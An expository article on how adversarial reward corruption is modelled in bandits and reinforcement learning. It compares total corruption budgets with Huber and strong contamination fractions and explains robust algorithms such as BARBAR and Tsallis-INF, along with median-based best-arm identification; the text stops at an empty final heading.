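# Total corruption budgets and contamination fractions in bandits and reinforcement learning

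## Two ways to limit an adversary who corrupts rewards

Someone may tamper with the feedback that a learning algorithm uses to choose actions by trial and error. Theorists want guarantees that hold as long as the tampering stays within some limit, which they commonly define in one of two ways. A corruption budget caps the total change an adversary may make over the whole run at a number C. A contamination fraction, which goes back to work by the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, lets each observation be bad with probability ε, or lets the adversary replace a share ε of a dataset. Budgets are commonly thought to suit algorithms that learn while they act, and fractions to suit fixed datasets and problems where the only aim is to identify the best option. Whether that division is right depends on details of the definitions that the two names often don't convey.

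### Bandits, regret and the rates without corruption

The simplest setting is the stochastic multi-armed bandit. A learner faces K options, called arms, and plays for T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner does not know the distributions and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news site that chooses a headline for each visitor. The headlines are the arms, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The site never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline, so it has to show some visitors headlines that may turn out to do poorly.

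Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ* for the largest of these means. The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), is the expected loss from pulling it once. Regret adds these losses up over the run:

R(T) = μ*·T − Σₜ μ(aₜ),

where aₜ is the arm that the learner plays in round t. Put differently, regret is the number of pulls of each arm times its gap, summed over the arms.

Without corruption, an arm's average reward after n pulls lies within about √(2 log T / n) of its true mean with high probability. A learner can therefore distinguish two arms whose means differ by Δ after pulling each on the order of log T/Δ² times. Each pull of the worse arm adds Δ to regret, so that arm contributes regret of order log T/Δ in total. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm that learns reliably can improve on this order, as *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) recounts.

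The expression log T/Δ grows without bound as the gap Δ shrinks, but a smaller gap also means that each mistake loses less reward. Regret is largest at a gap of about √(K/T), which is too small to detect reliably within T rounds but large enough for the losses to add up. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes such an instance: every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one whose probability is higher by √(K/T). Regret is then of order T × √(K/T) = √(KT). Standard algorithms match this up to a logarithmic factor. A guarantee under corruption is usually one of these two corruption-free rates plus a term for the corruption.

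### Other goals and other data

In best-arm identification, which arises in clinical trials and A/B tests of products, the learner only has to name the best arm at the end, and poor pulls along the way matter only because they use up samples. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, distinguishes two versions. In the fixed-confidence version, the learner must reach a given probability of being right with as few samples as possible. In the fixed-budget version, it has a given number of samples and tries to minimize the probability of error. ("Budget" here refers to samples, not to C.) A good strategy for regret is a poor one for best-arm identification, as *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) points out for the fixed-budget version. A learner with low regret stops pulling an arm soon after the arm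 starts to look bad, so it gathers little evidence about that arm.

In reinforcement learning, an action can affect later states as well as the immediate reward. An episodic Markov decision process has episodes of H steps. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the step, the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state and step, and its value is the expected total reward of one episode. Regret is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the learner used, summed over episodes. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step. In the general case, an adversary can corrupt the transitions between states as well as the rewards, so some papers count corrupted episodes instead of adding up changes to rewards.

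All of these learners work online, gathering their own data one choice at a time. An offline learner must produce a policy from a dataset that someone else has already collected, such as a hospital's log of patients, treatments and outcomes, without any further trials. Its success is usually measured by suboptimality, the difference in true value between the best policy (or another stated comparator) and the policy it returns. Suboptimality depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the dataset samples the states and actions that a good policy would visit. If the log contains no examples of a treatment, the learner has no direct evidence about it, even if the rest of the log is uncorrupted.

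### A cap on total change

The budget model for stochastic bandits comes from Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. Each round has four steps. The learner fixes the probability with which it will play each arm. Chance then draws a reward between 0 and 1 for every arm, including those that the learner will not play. The adversary looks at these rewards and at the history so far, and may change any of the rewards to another value between 0 and 1. Finally the learner draws its arm and sees that arm's reward, altered or not. With rₜ(a) for the original reward and r̃ₜ(a) for the altered one, the adversary must keep to

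Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C.

Each round uses an amount of the budget equal to the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward. Lowering every arm by 0.5 uses 0.5, the same as lowering a single arm by 0.5, and the change counts even if the learner plays an arm that the adversary left alone. With a budget of 100, the adversary can change a reward from 1 to 0 in 100 rounds, or change it by 0.1 in 1,000 rounds.

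Other papers also cap total corruption but measure it differently. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026), the adversary can act after the learner has chosen an arm, and only the change to that arm's reward counts toward the budget. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) lets C be the number of corrupted rounds, whatever the size of each corruption. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a cap on the number of corrupted rounds implies the same cap on the sum of the corruptions. The reverse is not true, since the thousand nudges above fit a budget of 100 but affect a thousand rounds.

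Lykouris and colleagues use click fraud as their leading example. An advertising platform learns which ads people click on, and a competitor who wants to suppress one ad can run a bot that repeatedly triggers it without clicking. The ad then seems unpopular, so the platform shows the competitor's ad instead. A corruption budget roughly describes this kind of attacker, who has limited means and chooses when to use them.

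### A share of bad samples

Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, brought Huber's model to bandits in the same year. Whenever the learner pulls an arm, a hidden coin comes up bad with probability ε. If the coin comes up good, the learner receives a draw from the arm's true distribution F. If it comes up bad, the draw comes from a distribution G of the adversary's making. The observation therefore follows the mixture

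(1 − ε)F + εG.

The adversary may choose any G, and a different one for each arm and round, but it cannot influence the coin. The number of bad samples is therefore random. It averages εN over N samples and, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes, has no firm upper limit.

Altschuler and colleagues describe a young researcher who surveys academics to find the department with the highest median salary. Some respondents obscure their pay, some convert currencies wrongly, and some give a yearly figure where the form asks for a monthly one, which makes their answer twelve times too large. Nobody chooses which answers will be wrong, and the fraction of wrong answers stays roughly the same however many people the researcher asks. Even with unlimited answers, the researcher could estimate each department's true median only to within some margin.

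Statisticians also study a harsher version called strong contamination. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) defines it with an adversary who inspects n samples drawn from the true distribution and can replace any εn of them with arbitrary points (Kamath writes η instead of ε). Unlike Huber's adversary, this one sees the data and can remove uncorrupted points as well as add corrupted ones.

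In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, about 500 land heads. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an adversary wants fewer heads. Under Huber contamination, about 100 tosses are corrupted at random, and the adversary makes them all tails. About half of those were heads, so about 450 heads remain. Under strong contamination, the adversary can choose which tosses to corrupt, so it turns 100 heads into tails and leaves about 400, removing twice as many heads for the same ε.

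Several models lie between these two. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an oblivious adversary who commits in advance to which samples it will corrupt and how, and who can coordinate the false values with one another but not with the honest data. Altschuler and colleagues define progressively stronger adversaries, starting from Huber's mixture. Their prescient adversary knows every reward and every coin, past and future, before it picks the false values. Their malicious adversary can also make the coin depend on the true reward, for example by corrupting mostly high rewards, as long as each pull still has an overall probability ε of being corrupted. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) lets a bandit adversary choose freely which rewards to corrupt, as long as the corrupted ones never make up more than a fraction ε of the rewards seen so far from any one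 arm.

### Three choices behind two labels

In practice, "budget" and "fraction" can differ in more than their units. Each term implies three separate choices about how to limit the adversary, and the terms do not always imply the same choices.

| Model | Allowance on a longer run | Who picks the bad samples | Size of one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption budget | C, unless the analyst lets C depend on T | the adversary | at most 1, and it uses up C |
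| Huber contamination | grows in proportion, on average | chance | no limit |
| Strong contamination | grows in proportion | the adversary, after seeing all the data | no limit |
| Running share per arm (*What You See May Not Be What You Get*) | grows in proportion, with a check at every moment | the adversary | no limit |

A fixed budget and a fixed fraction scale differently with the horizon T. A budget of 200 corrupted rewards is 2% of a run of 10,000 rounds and 0.02% of a run of a million. A fraction of 0.02 allows about 200 corrupted rewards in the shorter run and about 20,000 in the longer. But C can grow with T, and theorists study how fast it can grow before a guarantee becomes meaningless. A botnet whose activity keeps pace with a platform's traffic behaves more like a fraction, and even Lykouris and colleagues introduce their budget model as one in which the adversary can change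 "a small fraction of the rewards".

Under both a total budget and strong contamination, the adversary chooses which samples to corrupt, whereas in Huber's model they are chosen at random. A budgeted adversary can use its whole budget in the opening rounds, when the learner has little other data. In Huber's model, the bad samples are spread evenly over the run. Strong contamination rules out an early burst by limiting the running share of bad samples in each arm. At ε = 0.05, an arm must have 20 observations before one of them can be corrupted.

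The size of a single corruption matters because one corrupted sample can move the average, the most natural estimate, by any amount. Kamath illustrates this with an adversary who moves one sample extremely far from the rest. If a thousand salaries average 60,000 and a clerk records one of them as 60 million, the average roughly doubles. The median barely moves, because a huge value affects it no more than one just above the middle. For samples from a bell curve with known spread, the median's error under strong contamination is of order 1/√n + ε, however extreme the false values are.

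Most of this difference goes away if the learner knows the range of honest rewards. Di and Gu cap each round's corruption at 1, but only for convenience, they note, because a learner can clip any observed reward outside the plausible range, which reduces a huge corruption to a moderate one. Altschuler and colleagues observe that when both honest and false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, Huber contamination can shift an arm's mean by at most ε.

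Papers under either label also differ in two other ways. The adversary may act before or after the learner draws its arm. Regret may be measured on the true rewards, as in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019), or on the corrupted ones, as in Lykouris and colleagues.

### A two-arm example

In a small example, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise the reward is 0. The learner knows neither probability and plays for 10,000 rounds. The gap between the arms is 0.1, so each pull of arm B adds 0.1 to the regret, and a learner that always played B would have a regret of 1,000. Altered rewards must also be 0 or 1, since any other value would reveal the tampering. The adversary can therefore alter a reward only by flipping it, and each flip uses one unit of C.

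## The case for a budget: regret that grows with the total damage

Lykouris and colleagues introduced the budget model because they wanted guarantees that weaken gradually as corruption grows. The learner should lose little when an adversary corrupts little, even if it doesn't know in advance how much corruption will come or when. On a restaurant recommendation platform, one of their examples, competitors may post a burst of fake reviews, or building work next door may make a restaurant unpleasant for a month. Such disturbances aren't spread evenly over time, so a useful guarantee has to hold whatever their timing. Gupta and colleagues point to a more restrictive model from 2014, in which corruption could never shrink a gap by more than a constant factor at any moment. That condition rules out almost any corruption in the first rounds.

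### What it costs to hide a gap

Suppose the adversary in the two-arm example has a budget of 100 and wants arm A, the better arm, to look no better than arm B. Whenever arm A would give a reward of 1, the adversary flips it to 0 with probability 1/6. Arm A then shows a 1 with probability 0.5, just like arm B. This takes 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1 flips per round on average, so the budget lasts about 1,000 rounds.

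During those rounds the rewards contain no information about which arm is better. A learner that plays arm B throughout loses 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and a learner that alternates between the arms loses 50. No strategy can reliably avoid such losses, because the learner would see the same rewards if B were the better arm and the adversary were hiding that instead.

An adversary must use about Δ of its budget per round to hide a gap of Δ, so a budget of C hides the gap for about C/Δ rounds. The learner loses at most Δ in each of these rounds, or about C in total. This total does not depend on Δ, because a larger gap causes more loss per round but can be hidden for fewer rounds. The natural target for an algorithm is therefore its regret without corruption plus a term of order C.

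No algorithm can guarantee regret below order C, measured on the true rewards. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, which uses a budget of about C. Both arms then look like fair coins during those rounds, so with constant probability the learner's regret is of order C. The argument holds for any C up to T/2, even if the learner knows C.

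The budget matches the loss here because it adds up the sizes of the changes. *Taming the Monster Every Context* instead counts corrupted rounds. If the adversary lowered arm A's reward by a steady 0.1 instead of flipping it, that count would reach 1,000, ten times what the learner could lose.

### Why ordinary elimination fails

Standard algorithms fall far short of this target. Active arm elimination, a common algorithm for stochastic bandits, pulls the remaining arms in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. After n pulls of an arm, its interval extends about √(log T / n) on either side of the average. The algorithm permanently drops an arm when its interval lies entirely below another arm's. Without corruption, its regret is of the usual order, log T/Δ.

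Suppose the adversary flips every 1 from arm A to 0 at the start of the run. The algorithm pulls the arms in a fixed order, so the adversary knows when arm A is due and can corrupt only those rounds. Arm A's average is then 0 and arm B's is about 0.5. The intervals separate once 2√(log T / n) falls below 0.5, which for T = 10,000 takes about 147 pulls of each arm. By then the adversary has flipped about 88 rewards. The algorithm drops arm A and plays arm B for the remaining 9,700 rounds, for a total regret of about 985. With the same budget, the adversary could have caused a careful learner only about 88 regret by hiding the gap.

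The regret per flip grows as the run gets longer. Over a million rounds, the attack needs about 133 flips and causes regret of nearly 100,000. In general, corrupting the first O(log T) rounds is enough to cause regret proportional to T. The algorithm is vulnerable because it makes a permanent decision based on a few early observations. The better-known upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm is also vulnerable because it too relies heavily on early observations.

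This trick doesn't work on algorithms designed for fully adversarial rewards, such as Exp3. But these algorithms can't take advantage of most rewards being uncorrupted, so their regret guarantee is of order √T (up to logarithms) even when there is no corruption.

A simple repair is to widen the confidence intervals. C units of corruption can move the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to the width. The algorithm can then separate two arms after about log T/Δ² + C/Δ pulls. Multiplying by the gap Δ gives regret of about log T/Δ + C for each suboptimal arm, which is close to the target. However, the algorithm needs C as an input, and the wider intervals add to its regret even if no attack comes.

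### The multi-layer race

To avoid extra regret from guarding against attacks that never happen, Lykouris and colleagues first run two copies of the elimination algorithm, one fast and one slow. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Only the copy in use chooses an arm and records the reward.

The adversary must fix the corrupted rewards before the learner randomly picks a copy, so it can't target the slow one. Each unit of corruption reaches the slow copy with probability at most 1/C, so the slow copy receives about one unit of the whole budget on average. With probability 1 − δ, it receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units while it is exploring, and slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to account for that.

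The slow copy is reliable, but it needs about C times as many rounds to drop an arm, and in the meantime the fast copy may be playing the wrong one. So whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the learner removes it from the fast copy too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that is still active in the slow copy, so the best arm can return after the fast copy has wrongly dropped it.

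This version still needs C to set the probability of using the slow copy. The full algorithm, the multi-layer active arm elimination race, replaces the two copies with about log T layers and uses layer ℓ with probability of about 2^(−ℓ). When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. For any C, some layer is slow enough to receive almost no corruption. For C = 100, this is layer 7. The learner uses it in about one round out of 128, so it receives 100/128, or about 0.8, units of corruption on average.

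With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the race is at most of order

Σₐ [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T] / Δ(a) × log(KT/δ),

where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms. The budget C multiplies 1/Δ here because of the waiting time. A reliable layer needs about log T/Δ² pulls of a bad arm before it drops the arm, and for each of those pulls the faster layers may play the same arm about C times.

The race was the first algorithm with a guarantee of this kind that doesn't require C as an input, but its regret bound is far above the target. In the two-arm example with C = 100, the factor KC/Δ alone is 2 × 100/0.1 = 2,000. The bound is uninformative in that example because regret can't exceed 1,000 even if the learner plays arm B in every round.

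### BARBAR: bad arms get recourse

Gupta and colleagues gave an algorithm, BARBAR, whose regret bound adds a term for the total corruption instead of multiplying by it. BARBAR divides the run into epochs of growing length. In each epoch it pulls the arms that looked bad in the previous one less often, but it never drops an arm permanently.

At the start of epoch m, BARBAR has an estimated gap Δ̂ₘ₋₁(a) for every arm, initially 1. It then works as follows:

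1. It plans n(a) = λ/Δ̂ₘ₋₁(a)² pulls of each arm, where λ is a constant times a slowly growing logarithm. The epoch length Nₘ is the sum of these numbers.
2. In each round of the epoch, it picks arm a at random with probability n(a)/Nₘ.
3. At the end, it divides each arm's total reward in this epoch by n(a) to get an estimated mean r(a). It also computes r*, a cautious estimate of the best arm's mean, by subtracting Δ̂ₘ₋₁(a)/16 from each r(a) and taking the largest result.
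4. It sets the new estimated gap of arm a to r* − r(a), or to 2^(−m) if that is larger.

Because of the floor of 2^(−m), the most promising arms get about four times as many pulls in each epoch as in the one before. An arm with a large estimated gap gets only a few, but enough to show that an earlier estimate was wrong. BARBAR also discards the rewards from earlier epochs. Old corruption can still affect how many pulls it plans, but the effect fades quickly.

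The random order in step 2 protects the rarely pulled arms. Suppose BARBAR plans 400 pulls of an arm in an epoch of 10,000 rounds, and the adversary uses 100 units of its budget to corrupt that arm's rewards. The adversary doesn't know which rounds will go to the arm, and each round has a 4% chance of doing so. Only about 4 units of corruption therefore reach the rewards BARBAR observes, shifting the arm's average by about 4/400 = 0.01. If the adversary had known the 400 rounds in advance, it could have shifted the average by 100/400 = 0.25.

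In general, if the adversary spends Cₘ in epoch m, the expected corruption in an arm's total is at most Cₘ·n(a)/Nₘ. Dividing by n(a) gives an error of Cₘ/Nₘ, however rarely BARBAR pulls the arm. Gupta and colleagues prove that with high probability each estimated mean is within

2Cₘ/Nₘ + Δ̂ₘ₋₁(a)/16

of the true mean, for all arms and epochs at once.

The regret bound follows from much the same cancellation as in the hiding example. If Cₘ/Nₘ is well below an arm's true gap Δ, the estimated gap is either roughly right or wrong in a harmless direction, and the arm adds at most about λ/Δ regret in the next epoch. To make the arm look much better than it is, the adversary needs at least about Δ·Nₘ of corruption. The arm may then be pulled up to about 4Nₘ times in the next epoch, so the extra regret is at most about 4Δ·Nₘ, which is of the same order as the corruption. Any lingering effect shrinks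 eightfold with each further epoch, while the possible number of pulls grows only fourfold, so the total stays of order Cₘ.

A single attack can have this effect on every suboptimal arm at once, because lowering the best arm makes all the others look better. Adding up over arms and epochs gives a regret of at most order

KC + Σₐ (log T/Δ(a)) × log(K log T/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. BARBAR doesn't need to know C.

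On the hard instance, with gaps of about √(K/T), the KC term stays below the corruption-free regret of √(KT) as long as C is at most about √(T/K). With 10 arms and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 3,160 and √(T/K) is about 316, so corruption of a few hundred units leaves the guarantee at the same order of magnitude. The bound for the race on the same instance is about K^1.5·C·√T, which is worse than the corruption-free rate even at C = 1. But 316 units are just 0.03% of the total reward range over a million rounds. If C grows in proportion to T, an additive C term means a constant loss per round.

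These guarantees describe rates of growth, and their constants are large. In the two-arm example with δ = 0.01, the proof's λ is about 10,000, so the first epoch would last about 20,000 rounds, twice the length of the whole run.

### Removing the number of arms

BARBAR's regret bound has KC where the lower bound has only C. The algorithm can actually incur this extra factor of K, as Gupta and colleagues show with an attack on a problem where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other K − 1 arms always give 0. The adversary waits for a late epoch and sets the good arm's rewards to 0 throughout it, so that all arms look equally good. BARBAR ignores data from earlier epochs, so it pulls every arm about C times in the next one, for a regret of about (K − 1)C.

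But Gupta and colleagues also found that the factor disappears with a little extra knowledge. If the learner knows C, it can run ordinary elimination with epochs so long that even C units of corruption in a single epoch do little harm. It fills the extra rounds with the arm that currently looks best. If the adversary can corrupt only an initial stretch of unknown length, the learner can restart elimination from scratch at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Knowing the smallest gap or the best arm's mean also helps. They left open whether an algorithm could remove the factor without any such knowledge.

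The answer came from an algorithm called Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, had designed to do well on both stochastic and fully adversarial rewards. An expanded version of their paper applies it to corrupted rewards. The algorithm works with losses, which are 1 minus the rewards, and has no layers or epochs. After each round it divides the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm, and adds the result to a running total L(a) for the arm. The division makes up for the rounds in which it didn't play the arm, so the total is correct on average. In round t it then plays arm a with probability

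w(a) = 4 / [η·(L(a) − x)]², with η = 2/√t,

where x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Without corruption, the total loss of an arm with gap Δ exceeds that of the best arm by about Δt after t rounds, so the formula gives the arm a probability of about 1/(Δ²t). The arm therefore adds about Δ × 1/(Δ²t) = 1/(Δt) to the expected regret in round t, and summing over all T rounds gives the standard (log T)/Δ. The arm's probability never reaches zero, so the algorithm can recover from a bad start, as BARBAR can.

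The analysis under corruption is short if one considers only two arms and leaves out the smaller terms. Let N be the expected number of pulls of the worse arm, and let R be the regret measured on the rewards after corruption. Two facts about R hold at the same time:

- For any rewards at all, this algorithm keeps R below a constant times √(N log T).
- Without corruption R would equal ΔN, and corruption can reduce it by at most 2C, so R is at least ΔN − 2C.

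Together they give ΔN − 2C ≤ constant × √(N log T). The left side grows faster in N than the right side, so N, the number of pulls of the worse arm, is at most about C/Δ + log T/Δ². Each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret on the true rewards, so the total regret is at most about C + log T/Δ, which is the target.

With K arms, Zimmert and Seldin state the result for R, the regret on corrupted rewards. It is at most of order

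Σₐ log T/Δ(a) + √(C × Σₐ log T/Δ(a)).

*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) explains how to convert such a bound into one for the true rewards. The two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C, and the square root of a product is never more than the average of its two factors. The regret on true rewards is therefore at most of order C + Σₐ log T/Δ(a), where C is not multiplied by K. For ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and C = 100, the corruption term is about 90,000 in the bound for the race, 1,000 for BARBAR and 100 for Tsallis-INF, ignoring constants and logarithms.

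The improved bound has two limitations. BARBAR's guarantee holds with high probability in a single run, while that of Tsallis-INF holds only on average over many runs. Zimmert and Seldin also assume that there is only one best arm before corruption. They suspected that only their proof needed this assumption, and Ito reports that he later proved similar bounds for several best arms. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) tightens the logarithmic factors, and the one that multiplies C now shrinks as C grows.

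### Regret on the corrupted rewards

The square root in the bound for Tsallis-INF can't be compared directly with the additive C, because the Tsallis-INF bound is on regret that counts the corrupted rewards. Under that definition, hiding a gap completely does the learner no harm, since the two arms are equally good while the gap is hidden. The most damaging attack leaves a gap just too small for the learner to detect.

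Ito uses this attack for a lower bound. In the two-arm example, a budget of 100 can hold the gap down for about 1,000 rounds. A gap of roughly 1/√1,000, or 0.03, is at the edge of what a learner can detect in that time, and missing it costs about 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. Without the constants, that is √(C/Δ). With K arms the lower bound is of order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), up to a maximum of √(KT), so Tsallis-INF is within a factor of about log T of the best possible. (Ito proves this for a slightly more general class of environments that includes corrupted stochastic bandits.)

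Lykouris and colleagues also give a lower bound for regret on corrupted rewards, and it seems to contradict the square root. It applies to any algorithm whose expected regret is at most c·log T/Δ, for some constant c, on every two-arm problem without corruption. For any such algorithm and any two exponents 0 < α < β < 1, some budget C between T^α and T^β can be used to corrupt the rewards so that, with constant probability, the algorithm's regret is of order C.

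The proof uses the fact that an algorithm with logarithmic regret can pull a bad arm only about (log T)/Δ² times in the whole run. Divide the time between T^α and T^β into about log T stretches, each running from some round C to round 3C. In at least one of them, the algorithm pulls the bad arm only a constant number of times on average. The adversary makes the best arm look worse than the other by Δ until that stretch begins, and then stops. The algorithm rarely pulls the best arm during the stretch, so there is a good chance that it doesn't detect the change. It gains about ΔC over the best arm before the change, because the other arm gives higher rewards under corruption, and loses about 2ΔC during the stretch. Since Δ is a fixed constant here, the net loss is of order C.

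The two results are compatible because one concerns single runs and the other concerns averages. In some runs the algorithm notices the change quickly and keeps its early gain of ΔC, which counts as negative regret. Averaged over all runs, these gains can offset the losses from runs where the algorithm misses the change. An operator who has only one run may care more about the bad runs than about the average.

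The result also depends on the algorithm's regret without corruption. A second theorem by Lykouris and colleagues extends the result, in a slightly weaker form, to algorithms for which that regret is log T/Δ times another factor of less than log T. Gupta and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a higher power of log T in its regret without corruption could still avoid the result. When regret is measured on the true rewards, however, every algorithm has a loss of order C, whatever its regret without corruption.

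The appropriate kind of regret depends on the application. Gupta and colleagues argue that for click fraud and fake reviews only the honest rewards matter, because the aim is to satisfy real users. The building work next to the restaurant, however, spoils real dinners, and diners are better off elsewhere while it lasts. For that kind of corruption, regret on the corrupted rewards is the better measure.

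### Beyond separate arms

Researchers have since proved additive bounds for related problems. In contextual search, a learner repeatedly estimates a value that depends on d known features, such as the price a buyer will accept for a product, and gets only limited feedback on each guess. According to *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026), the first bound for a corrupted version was of order d³·log³T + C·log²T, and later work reduced it to d·log T + C. The 2026 paper treats a related problem, in which the learner infers a hidden objective from feedback that is sometimes false. Its bound is of order d + C, which doesn't grow with T. Each problem has its own measure of corruption, but the regret due to corruption still grows in proportion to that measure.

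In a linear bandit, each arm has a list of d known features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, so pulling one arm also gives information about others. In the contextual version, the available arms change from round to round. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He et al., 2022) proves a regret bound of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm estimates the weights by regression but gives less influence to observations with unusual combinations of features. These observations are the most informative, so a false reward there does the most damage. Reducing their influence limits how far each unit of corruption can move the estimate.

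The factor d in dC comes from an adversary who acts only after the learner has chosen an arm. Suppose there are d unrelated arms, one with a true reward of 1 and the rest with 0. The adversary sets the good arm's reward to 0 the first C times the learner plays it. Every arm returns 0 during this period, so the learner has to try a typical arm about C times before ruling it out, incurring regret of order dC. Di and Gu study an adversary who also acts after the learner chooses, in linear bandits where even the uncorrupted rewards can change arbitrarily over time.

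The same argument applies to ordinary bandits with K separate arms, where it gives a loss of order KC. The factor K that Tsallis-INF removes therefore returns if the adversary can see the learner's choice before acting. BARBAR and the multi-layer race also require the adversary to act first, because otherwise the learner's random choices don't dilute the corruption. A fraudster who decides in advance which ad to target fits this assumption, but one who sees which ad the platform shows before deciding whether to send a bot does not.

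## The case for a fraction: finding the best arm when true rewards are only partly identifiable

A total corruption budget describes an attacker with limited resources, but many errors keep occurring at some rate for as long as data is collected. A clinic that records one blood-pressure reading in fifty wrongly will probably go on doing so for the whole trial, so enrolling more patients produces more wrong readings. Altschuler and colleagues have this kind of error in mind, and their examples include surveys, drug trials in which staff mismeasure or misrecord responses, and tests of new software features with bugs that distort users' reactions but will be fixed before release. Such errors can also be arbitrarily large, since a typing slip can turn 120 into 12,000 as easily as into 121.

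Altschuler and colleagues object to regret as a goal when false rewards can be unbounded, so they study fixed-confidence best-arm identification, in which the learner must find the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. The best arm is defined by the true reward distributions, not the contaminated ones the learner sees.

### A shift that no amount of data reveals

Suppose an arm's true rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, and let c = ε/(1 − ε). The adversary draws its false values uniformly from two intervals, −1 − c to −1 and 1 to 1 + c. The false values are then as dense as the true ones, so the learner sees rewards that are uniform from −1 − c to 1 + c. For ε = 0.1, c is about 0.111, and the observed rewards are uniform from about −1.111 to 1.111.

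A different arm could produce the same observations. If the true interval is shifted up by 0.111, to run from −0.889 to 1.111, and the adversary fills the strip from −1.111 to −0.889, the mixture is again uniform from −1.111 to 1.111. The same is possible for any shift of up to 0.111 in either direction. With a million samples, we could estimate the observed distribution very precisely, but we still couldn't tell which part of it is true. The arm's true median could be anywhere between −0.111 and 0.111.

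Economists call this partial identifiability, which means the data can only narrow the answer to a range. Altschuler and colleagues compare it to a survey that asks people only for the decade of their birth. You can't work out their exact median age from the answers, however many people reply.

With two arms, the ambiguity in the gap between them is twice as large. If both arms look uniform from −1.111 to 1.111, arm A's median might be 0.111 and arm B's −0.111, or the other way round. Contamination can therefore hide a true gap of 0.2 completely, and no algorithm can recover it.

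This requires errors that affect the two arms differently. If the same false distribution contaminates both arms, and their true distributions have the same shape, the better arm never has the lower observed median. A faulty blood-pressure cuff that adds the same kind of error for every drug barely affects the ranking. But a researcher often can't rule out errors that make one drug look better, and the guarantees of Altschuler and colleagues cover those too.

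### Why the median holds up

A single huge error can ruin an average, and moderate errors can also distort it badly. If true salaries lie between zero and a million and 10% of the reported salaries are false, the average can be off by roughly 100,000 even when the false reports stay in the same range. That error could easily exceed the difference in average salary between two departments.

Discarding suspiciously large answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the true mean may itself depend on rare large values. Suppose 1% of a department's staff really earn 6 million, which adds 60,000 to its mean salary. If 1% of the answers may be false, a learner can't distinguish these salaries from typing errors or determine whether the 60,000 belongs in the mean. Altschuler and colleagues therefore define the best arm as the one with the highest true median. They also point out that some distributions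 have a median but no mean.

To push the median up as far as possible, the adversary places every false value above all the true ones. Out of 1,000 samples at ε = 0.1, about 900 are true and 100 are false. The middle of the combined list is then about the 500th of the 900 true values, which is their 55.6th percentile. If the adversary instead places all the false values at the bottom, the middle of the list is about the 400th true value, or the 44.4th percentile. In general, contamination can move the median no further than the points below which a share

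(1 − 2ε)/(2(1 − ε)) or 1/(2(1 − ε))

of the true distribution lies.

For the uniform arm, the 55.6th percentile is 0.111. This is exactly the shift that is undetectable with any amount of data, so no other estimator could do better in the worst case. If salaries follow a bell curve with a median of 60,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000, the 55.6th percentile is about 61,400, so 10% contamination moves the median by at most 1,400.

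The median does need enough true values close to it. Suppose 49% of a department earn about 40,000 and 51% earn about 100,000. The median is 100,000, but if 5% of the answers are false and low, it drops to 40,000. Altschuler and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the share of rewards below a value x rises at a minimum rate as x moves past the median. They write this rate as 1/(B·m₂), where m₂ is the median distance of a reward from the median (a measure of spread that outliers barely affect) and B is a constant that depends on the shape of the distribution. Under this assumption, contamination can move the median by at most

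U = B·m₂·ε / (2(1 − ε)).

For the uniform arm, m₂ is 0.5 and B is 4, which again gives ε/(1 − ε).

Random error adds to this bias but shrinks as the learner takes more samples. To bring the sample median within U + E of the true one with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs about 2(B·m₂/E)² × log(2/δ) samples, provided this number exceeds a certain minimum. For the uniform arm, about 12,000 samples are enough to estimate the median to within 0.111 + 0.05 with 95% confidence. More samples reduce the 0.05 due to random error but not the 0.111 due to bias.

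### The effective gap

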